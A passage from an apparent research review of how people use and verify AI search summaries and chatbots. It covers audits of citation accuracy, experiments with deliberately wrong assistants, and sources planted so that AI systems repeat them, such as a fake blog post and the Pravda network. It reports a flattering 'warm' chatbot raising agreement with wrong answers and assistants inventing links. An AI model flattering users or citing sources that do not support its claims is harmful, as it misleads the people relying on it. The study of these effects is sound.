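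The sample also limits how far the result extends, because it contains no phone users and people who take surveys for money may search differently from others. It was smaller than the roughly 1,500 participants Agarwal and Sen had planned for in their trial registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026). This made small effects harder to detect, but the main effect is far too large for that to matter.

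The results for AI Mode are much less certain. People in that group averaged 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53 for people using ordinary Google, counting searches with and without an Overview. They also rated their satisfaction more than a point lower. But many of them removed the extension or installed another one to get around it, so the figures describe only those who kept using AI Mode. The people who disliked it most had left, so the full group's ratings would probably have been even lower. Those who stayed may have been unusually happy to take an answer without opening a page, which would exaggerate the drop in clicks. But Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search, however many questions it contained, which would make the drop look smaller. None of these people chose AI Mode, and people who choose a conversational assistant may behave differently.

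### Why a click is not a check

The experiment shows that Overviews reduce visits to websites, but it doesn't show whether they reduce verification. As with Wikipedia's references, people often open a page because they want more information, and even someone who means to check a claim may read only the headline.

A missing click is equally ambiguous. The person may have accepted a false answer, but may also have:

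- known the answer already and wanted only a reminder;
- compared the Overview with the short descriptions under the other results, which takes no click;
- disbelieved the Overview and searched again in different words;
- decided that the question was not worth two minutes of checking; or
- ignored the Overview, found nothing useful and given up.

Accepting an AI Overview without clicking through to a source does no harm if the Overview is right. Browsing records don't show which answers were wrong or what each person believed afterwards, so they can't be used to work out how many of the missing clicks reflect misplaced trust.

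The comparison also needs a fair starting point. Before Overviews, someone who opened only the first result had not verified anything either. The figures in the table put a ceiling on how often people opened more than one result. Every search with a click adds at least one click to the average, and anything left over must come from second and later clicks. Therefore

share of searches with two or more clicks ≤ average clicks − share of searches with at least one click

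With Overviews hidden, this gives 0.62 − 0.46 = 0.16, so people opened two or more results in at most 16% of these searches. With Overviews shown, the limit is 0.37 − 0.27 = 0.10, or 10%. But a person who reads an Overview and then opens one page has also seen two accounts, which could have happened in up to 27% of those searches. So Overviews might have made people more or less likely to compare sources, or made no difference.

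These are upper limits, and the real figures are surely lower, because some people who clicked had skipped the Overview and a page that the Overview cites is not an independent source. The limits also leave out people who compared sources across several searches or followed links from one page to another. Even so, the figures suggest that most people were not comparing pages in the first place. For them, an Overview replaced one unchecked source with another, and whether they were worse off depends on which was more accurate.

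A person who opens a page can see who wrote it, when, and perhaps on what evidence, and can use those details to decide whether to look further. An Overview combines several pages into one paragraph, typically about 67 words long in Pew's data, and readers lose most of those details unless they follow the links.

### How far stated habits match behaviour

The surveys and the browsing records seem to conflict. In one survey, 44% of chatbot news users said they often click through to sources. Even if they did so after only one answer in four, and everyone else never did, about 11% of answers would lead to a click on a source. Pew recorded such clicks on 1% of pages with an AI summary. Some of the difference may be due to people exaggerating how often they click, as web users did in the older studies. But the survey covered people who chose to get news from a chatbot and were unusually interested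 in news, while Pew's records covered every kind of Google search, including many that require no source. To measure the exaggeration, researchers would have to ask people how often they check sources and then observe the same people using the same assistant.

In the experiment, hardly anyone in the group without Overviews noticed their absence over two weeks, although Google would have shown them on about two searches in five. People's estimates of how often they see AI summaries are therefore probably rough at best.

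The evidence on age also diverges. In Pew's surveys, younger adults are the most likely to say they read AI summaries, and adults aged 65 and over are the least likely. In the April draft of the experiment, however, Overviews reduced clicks to websites more among people older than 37 (by about 0.32 per search) than among younger people (0.18). Older people may read the summaries more than they realise, or younger people may read them and click anyway.

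Before the trial, Agarwal and Sen also asked participants how much they trusted AI-generated information. When an Overview appeared, people who had rated their trust at 4 or 5 out of 5 clicked about 0.10 fewer results per search than the rest. When the extension hid the Overview, the difference shrank to about 0.02. This is consistent with people acting on the trust they report, but the change between the two conditions could have been due to chance. The pattern was clearer for people who had said they were comfortable using AI tools. They clicked 0.14 fewer results than others when an Overview appeared, and almost the same number when it was hidden.

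## What a person who checks an AI answer would find

Opening the page an AI answer cites helps only if the page has enough information to show whether the answer is right. Researchers and journalists have audited assistants by checking large numbers of answers for three separate things: whether the answer is true, whether the cited page exists, and whether that page supports the sentence that links to it. A true sentence may link to a page about something else, and comparing a false sentence with its cited page won't reveal the error if the page makes the same mistake.

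### One answer traced to its sources

In June 2025 Radio France asked Google's Gemini, in French, whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. The answer appears in the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and its British member. Someone who tried to verify it would have found the following:

| Gemini's claim | Source it gave | What a checker would find |
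|---|---|---|
| A Radio France segment said that Musk gave the salute | A link | The link opens a video from a British newspaper, the *Telegraph*, with none of this information. The segment is satire. |
| A quotation from the segment | The same link | Radio France's transcript has different words. |
| Wikipedia lists an accusation that he gave the salute at a Trump inauguration rally | Wikipedia, without a link | The reader has to find the page. |
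| The gesture was part of Musk's appeals to white supremacists and others | The same Wikipedia page, without a link | Wikipedia attributes this to "some media outlets" and cites a *Le Monde* article behind a paywall. |

The only link in the answer works, but it supports none of the answer's claims. A reader would have needed a radio transcript and a newspaper subscription to trace those claims, and would still have had to judge the gesture for themselves.

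### News answers in 2025

For the full study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Copilot, Gemini (running Gemini 2.5 Flash) and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from real audiences, and journalists at the broadcasters scored 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and any slant the assistant added. A toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the study defines a "significant issue" as one that could materially mislead the user.

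The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, though only 20% had a significant problem with accuracy. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

The wording of the questions probably made Gemini look worse. Each one began with a request that few ordinary users would make, such as "Use DW sources where possible", and Gemini often responded by crediting the broadcaster while linking to another source or giving no link. The journalists noted such claims in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. But 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page, and the request does not easily explain that.

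The audit's results also depended on which questions it asked. 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The journalists who did the scoring also worked for organisations that want more control over how assistants use their reporting. Hume would have trusted their testimony less for that reason, though they were also the people most likely to notice when an assistant misquoted their own work.

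The BBC had run a smaller study six months earlier. Between that study and the later one, the share of answers in the BBC's sample with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. The first study used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate the improvement. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the broadcasters were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still gave the 2025 figures. Those figures describe models that OpenAI and Google have since replaced, so they are poor estimates of how often assistants err now.

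### How accurate answers were in 2026

The *New York Times* commissioned the best-known test of AI Overviews from Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models. Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025, when the Overviews used Gemini 2, and repeated them in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, according to the *Times* article, which the Miami Herald reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*

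The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers. OpenAI built it to be difficult, mostly keeping questions that one of its earlier models had answered incorrectly. Google objected that the set contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that on Google's own corrected version, Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their original results. That answers the objection about errors but not the one about what people search for, because Google made its version from the same hard questions. People who search for opening hours or a film's release date probably see fewer wrong answers than Oumi did.

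The article also reports that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. This calculation assumes that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions and that every search produces an Overview, but only about 41% of searches did in Agarwal and Sen's experiment.

Results for health questions were less reassuring. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and graded the Overviews against criteria written by doctors. A general check found no factual error in 93.4% of Overviews. But for 2,065 questions, the doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the Overviews for those questions made at least one such claim. Even among Overviews that had passed the general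 check, 28% did so. Graders who are asked only whether an answer looks correct can evidently miss errors that a specialist would know to look for.

The Overviews more often left things out. They earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but 21.6% for completeness. The doctors had written their criteria for chatbots, which give longer answers, so the scores probably make the Overviews look worse than they are. The Overviews did well on emergency questions, where delay would be most dangerous, referring people to care with suitable urgency 94.9% of the time.

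The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, describes many reliable answers, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims around sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or applied a rule from one part of the United Kingdom to all of it, and their answers could change from one day to the next. Google's AI Overviews can change within seconds, so a user who repeats a question and gets a different answer has a reason to doubt both. Getting the same answer twice is a much weaker reason to trust it, because an assistant can repeat a mistake.

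### Real links that don't support the claim

In 2025 the broadcasters found that Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT sometimes invented links, including links to the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly deleted an article. A dead link gives the reader a reason to doubt the answer, but someone who only glances at a real page on the right subject may think it confirms the answer.

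*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three Chinese models on unsolved questions in biomedicine and found that invented sources were uncommon. Nearly all the papers that Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 cited existed, though GLM-5.1 made up many clinical-trial numbers. Of 4,649 real citations from the three models, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. Unsolved questions are an especially hard test, and few people ask them.

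For everyday searches, the largest audit is by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. They entered 55,393 trending queries into Google in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 Overviews, which they scored in three steps:

1. Software split each Overview into claims that state one fact each. An Overview about the 2026 draft of American football players became 13 claims, covering its dates, its city and the channels showing it.
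2. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, compared each claim with the full text of all the cited pages it could obtain.
3. Two people checked samples of both steps. They agreed with the model on 98 of 100 verdicts, but found that the software had missed about 17% of the facts. In the draft example, it left out the main channel, ESPN.

Of 98,020 claims, the cited pages clearly supported 84.6% and supported another 4.4% in vaguer terms. The pages did not mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7% and conflicted with each other on 1.4%, which leaves about 11% unsupported. The true share may be lower, because weather pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them and the researchers did not read social media pages. If the social media pages supported every claim counted as unsupported in the Overviews that cited them, the share would fall to about 5%.

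### Why audits of the same product disagree

Three audits of AI Overviews in 2026 reached quite different figures for how often the citations supported the text:

| Audit | Questions | What the claims were compared with | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi | Hard factual questions | The passages that Google's links pointed to | 67% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches, about half on sport | The full text of the cited pages | 89% |
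| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, typically about 31 words long | The cited pages | 57% |

Oumi's method was stricter than most readers would be, because the support for a claim may be elsewhere on the page, outside the passage that Google highlights. The gap between the other two audits is harder to explain. On health searches alone, Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of claims, while Agnoli and colleagues found it for 57%.

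Part of that gap comes from the software that judged the claims. Agnoli and colleagues used an earlier version of Oumi's tool, which rated only 47% of statements as supported. When people rechecked 100 statements, they disagreed with the tool on 19, and in 16 of those they thought the page did support the statement. Correcting for this raised the estimate to 57%, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%. Even the top of that range is far below 95%, so the longer and more complicated questions probably account for much of the rest of the gap. Another 20.8% of all the statements were factual claims with no citation for a reader to check.

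Audits also differ in whether they count claims or whole answers. In Xu and colleagues' audit, 89% of the claims had support, but only 42% of the Overviews were supported throughout, because a typical one contained about a dozen claims. Readers can confuse the two measures. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that 50–90% of *responses* from seven models in an older test by Wu and colleagues were not fully supported by their sources, but Xu and colleagues quote the same range as a share of *statements*. In Wu and colleagues' test, about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported.

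The cited websites were mostly respectable. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, those in Xu and colleagues' audit averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the results on Google's first page. Google's top result was slightly more credible on average than the Overview's sources for the same searches, at 0.78 compared with 0.74. For health questions, Agnoli and colleagues found that Overviews relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD, and less on hospitals and government services, than Google's top five results did.

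### What an unsupported claim tells the reader

A reader who finds that a page does not support an answer may conclude that the answer is wrong. Oumi's figures show why that would often be a mistake. In February 2026, 56% of the correct Overviews contained something that their sources did not fully support. Out of 100 Overviews, then:

- 40 were correct and fully supported;
- 51 were correct but contained an unsupported claim; and
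- 9 were wrong.

A reader who rejected every Overview containing an unsupported claim would discard 51 correct answers to avoid nine wrong ones, even if all nine wrong answers contained such a claim. Someone who checked only the sentence that answered the question would do better, because Oumi also counted unsupported side details. But Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an Overview's sources supported it and how accurate it was. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. This may be because the model writes mainly from what it learned in training.

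The move to Gemini 3 therefore gave more correct answers to people who accept Overviews without checking, but fewer answers that were both correct and fully supported to people who check. The share of Overviews that met both conditions fell from about 54% to 40%, because more of the correct answers contained an unsupported claim than in October, when 37% did.

Two mistakes described in the *Times* article show how much a reader's check depends on the linked pages. According to one Overview, there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joining the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but it linked to the organisation's own list, which included him, so a reader could have found the error with one click. Another gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but it was 1986. Of its three links, a Facebook post gave no date, a travel blog was inexact, and Wikipedia gave both years. A reader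 who followed all three would have had reason to doubt the answer, but would have needed another source to settle it, such as the Jamaican newspaper report from the day after the opening.

### When the source was written by AI or planted

Even a page that supports the answer may not be independent of it. If an AI model wrote the page, the reader may be checking a mistake against a copy of itself. This circular confirmation can also happen when someone publishes a false claim so that assistants will find and repeat it.

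In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) looked for AI-written pages among the sources that four assistants cited when answering 712 questions on politics, health and the environment. They ran the text of 19,154 pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, and it flagged about 16%. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The real figures may be higher, because in tests Pangram wrongly flagged none of 200 human texts but missed about 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI content.

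AI-written pages may be accurate, and a person may have checked them before publication. The 16% figure is the share of sources that might be circular. The audit did not test whether any of these pages had led an assistant into an error.

Planting a false source can be very easy. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a championship he had made up. A day later, Google's AI was repeating the claim that he had won. Google replied that its protections block the overwhelming majority of spam and that most such examples involve searches nobody would really make. The second point is partly right, because Germain succeeded on a subject nobody else had written about, which made it a data void. But people do search for little-known companies and new medical products, and these may be data voids too.

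The best-documented attempt on a larger scale is the Pravda network, a group of websites that the French government agency Viginum exposed in 2024. The sites republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages but attract few human readers, so some researchers suspect that the sites are aimed at AI models. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers.

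Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed that account in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published later in 2025. In their own test of four chatbots, only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. The references appeared mostly on obscure subjects with little reliable coverage, so the researchers attributed them to these data voids rather than to successful manipulation of the models.

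Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from the questions they asked. NewsGuard asked about each claim neutrally, then in a way that assumed it was true, and then as someone trying to spread it, so two-thirds of its prompts pushed the chatbot towards the false answer. A chatbot can also pick up a Kremlin claim from Russian state media without encountering the network, so repeating one does not show that the network had any effect. Links are better evidence, and the two studies' results are much closer on those. NewsGuard found links to the network's articles in 56 of 450 answers, or about 12%, while 8% of answers in the other study referred to the network's sites. Neither figure estimates how often ordinary users encounter these sites, since both teams chose subjects on which the network was active.

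A quick check could easily mislead a user who does meet one. The network publishes the same story on many sites, so a search for its wording may return several pages that seem to agree. The extra copies add no evidence, just as agreement from the disciples of Goldman's guru adds none.

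## Experiments on whether people catch wrong answers

Experimenters can measure how often people believe a wrong answer by deciding in advance which answers will be wrong and recording what participants do with them. Audits measure only how often assistants are wrong, and browsing records measure only how often people open a source.

### A chatbot that was wrong on half the questions

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions. Each page displayed an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, with working links. Each person saw right answers to about three of the questions, chosen at random, and wrong answers to the rest, and nobody told them that some answers were wrong. They could question the chatbot further, press a button that opened a Google search, or go to any other site. A browser extension recorded the addresses of the pages they opened.

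One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror:

- **True answer:** bottlenose dolphins, in a study from 2001.
- **False answer:** Asian elephants, in a study from 2006.

The elephant study became better known, and several sources wrongly call it the first. Someone who doubted the chatbot and searched for elephants and mirrors could easily find a page with the same wrong answer. To catch the error, they had to compare the dates of the two studies. For each question, Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's false answer.

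At least one answer counted as false was debatable. The question asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. In the answer key, 2009 (France) was correct and 2000 (Estonia) was wrong. Yazan and colleagues acknowledge that Estonia would be correct if the question were about the first country to declare such a right. Participants did far worse on this question than on any other, and some who agreed with the chatbot may have read the question differently.

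### Who checked and whether it helped

Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one page outside AI tools for every one of the six questions, 63 did so for none, and only 54 did so for some. Yet when asked afterwards how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking only some answers. Some of them may have checked with another AI tool, which these counts leave out, but the gap also suggests that people see their checking as more selective than it is.

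The count of outside pages includes the Google results page that opened when people pressed the search button, so someone who only glanced at the results still counted as having viewed an outside page. Only about 1% of the outside pages, or roughly 20 out of 2,000, came from links the chatbot supplied. People who wanted to check almost always started their own search, which at least gave them a chance of finding an independent source.

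Participants were no more likely to open an outside page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, evidently because the wrong answers seemed no more doubtful to them. Whether they checked depended mostly on differences between participants.

Opening more outside pages was not associated with more correct answers either. This is less surprising because Yazan and colleagues chose the false answers in a way that meant the search results often contained the same mistake. They also suggest that many participants stopped at the first page that agreed with the chatbot. Whether the chatbot's answer was right mattered most. A right answer multiplied the odds of a correct response by about eight, which would raise a 50% chance of being correct to 89%.

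Trust in chatbots helped people when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Compared with someone of average trust, a person whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 1.7 times the odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was right, but only 0.7 times the odds when it was wrong. The two effects cancelled out over all six questions, so anyone looking only at total scores would have concluded that trust made no difference. More trusting people were also much less likely to open outside pages.

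Yazan and colleagues treat trust as an attitude people had before the experiment, but they measured it after the questions. Someone who had just noticed three of the chatbot's mistakes might well report less trust as a result. The same problem affects their finding that people rejected the chatbot's answer more often when they thought the question was too hard for it. Participants gave that rating after answering, when some of them had already found a contradictory source.

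Knowledge of AI also seemed to help. People who were more familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "token" gave more correct answers when the chatbot was wrong, although they were no more likely to open other pages. They may have been more critical of what they found.

### Whether consulting a second AI helped

Participants who visited other AI tools, including Google's AI summaries, answered more questions correctly. Yazan and colleagues suggest that users check a chatbot's answers this way, but the finding is a correlation, because participants chose whether to consult another AI.

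A further analysis found that people who generally consulted more AI sources than others were more accurate, but that a given person was no more likely to answer a question correctly when they consulted more of them than usual. If the second AI was correcting mistakes, it should have helped on the questions where people used it. The people who used several AI tools may instead have been more practised or more careful in general.

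Consulting a second AI was clearly linked with accuracy only when the chatbot was right. When the chatbot was wrong, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. Other AI tools may therefore have reassured people about right answers more than they exposed wrong ones, which would fit the evidence that assistants tend to make the same mistakes. A second AI could still be useful, because people may consult one mainly on the hardest questions, which would hide some of the benefit. Only an experiment that decided at random who consults a second assistant could settle the matter.

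### Whether a friendly tone makes errors easier to accept

Software randomly assigned each participant to a neutral or a warm chatbot, so the experiment provides stronger evidence about the effect of tone than about the effect of trust. The warm chatbot gave the same answers as the neutral one, but opened with "Amazing question!" and offered to explore the subject further.

The odds that people agreed with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot. If tone had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. Few participants seemed aware of any influence, and only seven mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining their decisions.

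The difference in agreement narrowly missed statistical significance when the chatbot was right, and also when Yazan and colleagues analysed right and wrong answers together. Warmth did not clearly reduce accuracy, even on the questions where the chatbot was wrong. Agreement with wrong answers could rise without accuracy falling because each question had four options, and a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

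Yazan and colleagues found that the warm chatbot multiplied the odds of agreement by about 2.1 when it was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. They conclude that warmth matters when people are uncertain because the chatbot's answer conflicts with other sources. But the two estimates are so close that a friendly tone may simply make people slightly more likely to agree whatever the answer, or one of several tests may have reached statistical significance by chance.

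### Reasoning puzzles with a secretly unreliable assistant

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles instead of factual questions. Its three experiments covered 1,372 people and 9,593 attempts at puzzles from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents.

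Participants could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o as much as they liked, or ignore it. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 121 people had no assistant and 238 had one. Those without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right, about 25 percentage points more, and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, about 14 points fewer. These figures include puzzles on which people had the assistant but didn't consult it. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

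The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. The results were:

| Experiment and condition | Puzzles solved without the assistant | Puzzles solved with the assistant (right half the time) | Wrong answers followed, when consulted |
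|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In a laboratory | 45.8% | about 51% | 79.8% |
| 2. No time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% | 74.6% |
| 2. 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 38.9% | 72.3% |
| 3. No bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% | 80.0% |
| 3. Bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% | 57.7% |

In the second and third experiments, the figures without the assistant come from just one puzzle per person, so they are less precise.

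The assistant also made people more confident. In the first experiment, people who had it rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0 out of 100 on average, 11.7 points higher than the 65.3 average for those without it. Their accuracy was only about five points higher. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not clearly less confident. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked about confidence after every puzzle and found it was about the same whether the assistant was set to be right or wrong. A user who checks only when unsure would therefore have missed many of these errors.

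### What bonuses and feedback changed

People who received a bonus and feedback rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, while those who received neither rejected 20.0%. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than more suspicious of everything it said.

People given bonuses and feedback still did worse with a wrong assistant than with none. They solved 45.5% of the puzzles when the assistant was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% on the puzzle they faced alone, a drop of about 19 percentage points. Without a bonus or feedback, the figures were 30.7% and 42.4%, a drop of about 12 points. Bonuses and feedback made people better at the puzzles, but there is little sign that they reduced the harm from wrong advice.

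The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, because the same people received both. The feedback is less realistic than the money, because it let participants discover within a few puzzles that the assistant was often wrong.

### What "cognitive surrender" means

Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keep thinking about the task. Across all three experiments, people who consulted the assistant when it was wrong followed its answer 73.2% of the time and rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time. Shaw and Nave counted the first group of responses as surrender and the second as offloading. In the other 7.1% of cases,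 people rejected the assistant's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

However, an answer alone doesn't show how much thought went into it. The assistant gave the wrong answers that people tend to think of themselves, so Shaw and Nave's measure would count someone as surrendering even if they had reached "10 cents" on their own before the assistant told them the same thing.

In the first experiment, out of every 100 puzzles on which the assistant was set to be wrong, people consulted it on about 53 and followed it on about 42. But they solved only about 14 fewer puzzles than people without an assistant did, so in most of the 42 cases they would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway. In those cases the assistant failed to help and may have made people surer of their mistake, but it did not lead them to abandon a right answer.

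Shaw and Nave also write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a system that performs better than oneself can be the best choice. Their own results support this more strongly than they acknowledge. In four of the five rows of the table, people did somewhat better with an assistant that was wrong half the time than with no assistant, and in the fifth there was hardly any difference. If an assistant is right a share *a* of the time and people use it as they did in the first experiment, they will solve

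71.0% × *a* + 31.5% × (1 − *a*)

of the puzzles. This equals the 45.8% that people solved alone when *a* is about 0.36. An assistant that was right more than about 36% of the time would therefore have improved the average score, though a person who could already solve the puzzles would have needed a much better one.

The causes of surrender are less clear. Participants who said they trusted AI more followed more of the wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer, but these are correlations too. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), points out that Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-like features cause surrender.

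### Assistants compared with ordinary search

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) compared an AI tool with web search. This is fairer than a comparison with unaided thought, which would overstate the tool's benefit because most people without an assistant would search the web to answer a factual question. The 90 participants were asked to choose between pairs of cars according to the ratio of cargo space to length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and the others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model.

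On four routine pairs, users of the AI tool chose correctly 95.3% of the time and search users 92.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. The AI users took less than half as long per decision (1.6 minutes compared with 3.4). For one car in the fifth pair, the model often reported the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that pair, 47% of the AI users chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search users.

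The model made this mistake without being told to, which makes it more realistic than a planted one. The wrong cargo space figure was suspiciously small for a large car, yet no participant who saw it asked about that car's cargo space again. Of the 30 people who asked the tool only one question about the fifth pair of cars, the 23 who received a wrong answer all chose the wrong car, and the seven who received a right answer all chose the right one. Both groups rated the information they had received as equally reliable.

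In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) asked 261 people one medical question each, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag (it does). For some participants, the researchers placed an AI summary with a deliberately wrong answer above the search results. Some of these people also had a chatbot that suggested ways to check information but would not answer the question itself. The chatbot did not significantly improve their accuracy, which Bink and colleagues attribute partly to chatting leaving less time to explore the results.

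When researchers let the assistants answer normally, people who used them usually did as well as people who searched. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), 1,147 people in Britain used either a search engine or one of three chatbots to research political subjects such as immigration and climate change. They rated their agreement with true and false statements before and after the research. Both groups came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less, by about the same amount. The chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for the search users.

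That paper's title is slightly too strong. People using chatbots could plausibly have learned anywhere from about a third less to about half more than people using search engines. The search engines may also have shown AI summaries, which would have made the two groups more alike. But these chatbots mostly could not search the web, so current ones might do better.

In two nationally representative American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, Taylor and Richey (*AI chatbots and political learning*) found that people learned about as much from ChatGPT as from Google, though ChatGPT users understood what they had read somewhat better.

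Assistants can help people judge claims they have come across elsewhere. In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI tool that gathers evidence about a claim, while others searched for themselves. Those with the tool made the largest immediate gains in accuracy, but those who had searched for themselves did better on new claims ten days later. The researchers added the self-search group in a later phase, so this comparison is weaker than if they had randomly assigned everyone at the start.

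For questions with no single right answer, the choice of tool may matter less. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, had 194 people use a chatbot or a search engine to research debated topics, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They expected the chatbot users to learn fewer new arguments and reason less critically, but found no significant difference. With so few people, they could have missed a moderate difference. They also cite much larger experiments by Melumad and Yun, in which people who used AI summaries gained shallower knowledge than people who searched the web.

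These results are compatible. People do about as well with assistants as with search when the assistants' answers are mostly right, but much worse when the answers are wrong, because they seldom notice the errors. Average accuracy can hide this difference. Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment by Si and colleagues (2024) in which people checked claims faster with ChatGPT's explanations than with Wikipedia passages and were about as accurate overall, but did worse on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong.

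How rare errors must be for the assistant to come out ahead depends on the alternative. In the car experiment, AI users were 3 percentage points more accurate than search users on routine pairs and 46 points less accurate on the difficult one. If a share *h* of all comparisons were as difficult, the two tools would be equally accurate when

3 × (1 − *h*) = 46 × *h*

which gives *h* ≈ 6%. This is only an illustration, because the 3-point advantage may not be real, in which case any such errors would put the AI tool behind on accuracy. Still, an assistant that is wrong half the time can beat unaided guessing at puzzles, while one that has trouble with a small share of questions can lose to a good search engine.

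### How far planted errors resemble real ones

In the experiments by Yazan and colleagues and by Shaw and Nave, half the answers were wrong, far more than in the recent audits of AI Overviews. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that chatbots were known to get wrong, but newer models answered most of them correctly, so they wrote five of their six questions themselves. The rate at which people accept wrong answers is therefore much higher than the rate at which an assistant would mislead them overall. If users followed 79.8% of wrong answers from an assistant that was wrong 9% of the time, it would mislead them on about 7% of their questions.

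People may follow a larger share of wrong answers when errors are rare. Someone who has seen 20 right answers in a row has less reason to question the next one than a participant who has just found two mistakes. An experiment with a high error rate can therefore exaggerate both how often assistants mislead people and how well people catch a given error.

The stakes were also small. Yazan and colleagues paid £12.50 an hour plus an accuracy bonus of £0.10 per question. If a participant knew that the chatbot was wrong half the time and had a perfect way to check it, checking would have earned an average of 5 pence per question, or about 14 seconds' pay at the hourly rate. Judged by money alone, the 63 people who never opened an outside page chose sensibly, and the 82 who opened one every time worked for less than their normal rate. People choosing a medical treatment have much more to lose,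 and some would surely check more, but the bonuses in Shaw and Nave's third experiment were too small to show how much more.

Participants also did not choose the questions. Those in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues rated their familiarity with the subjects at about 2 out of 7, so few of them knew enough to suspect a wrong answer. People who ask an assistant about their own job or illness often know more, although they also ask about things that are completely new to them.

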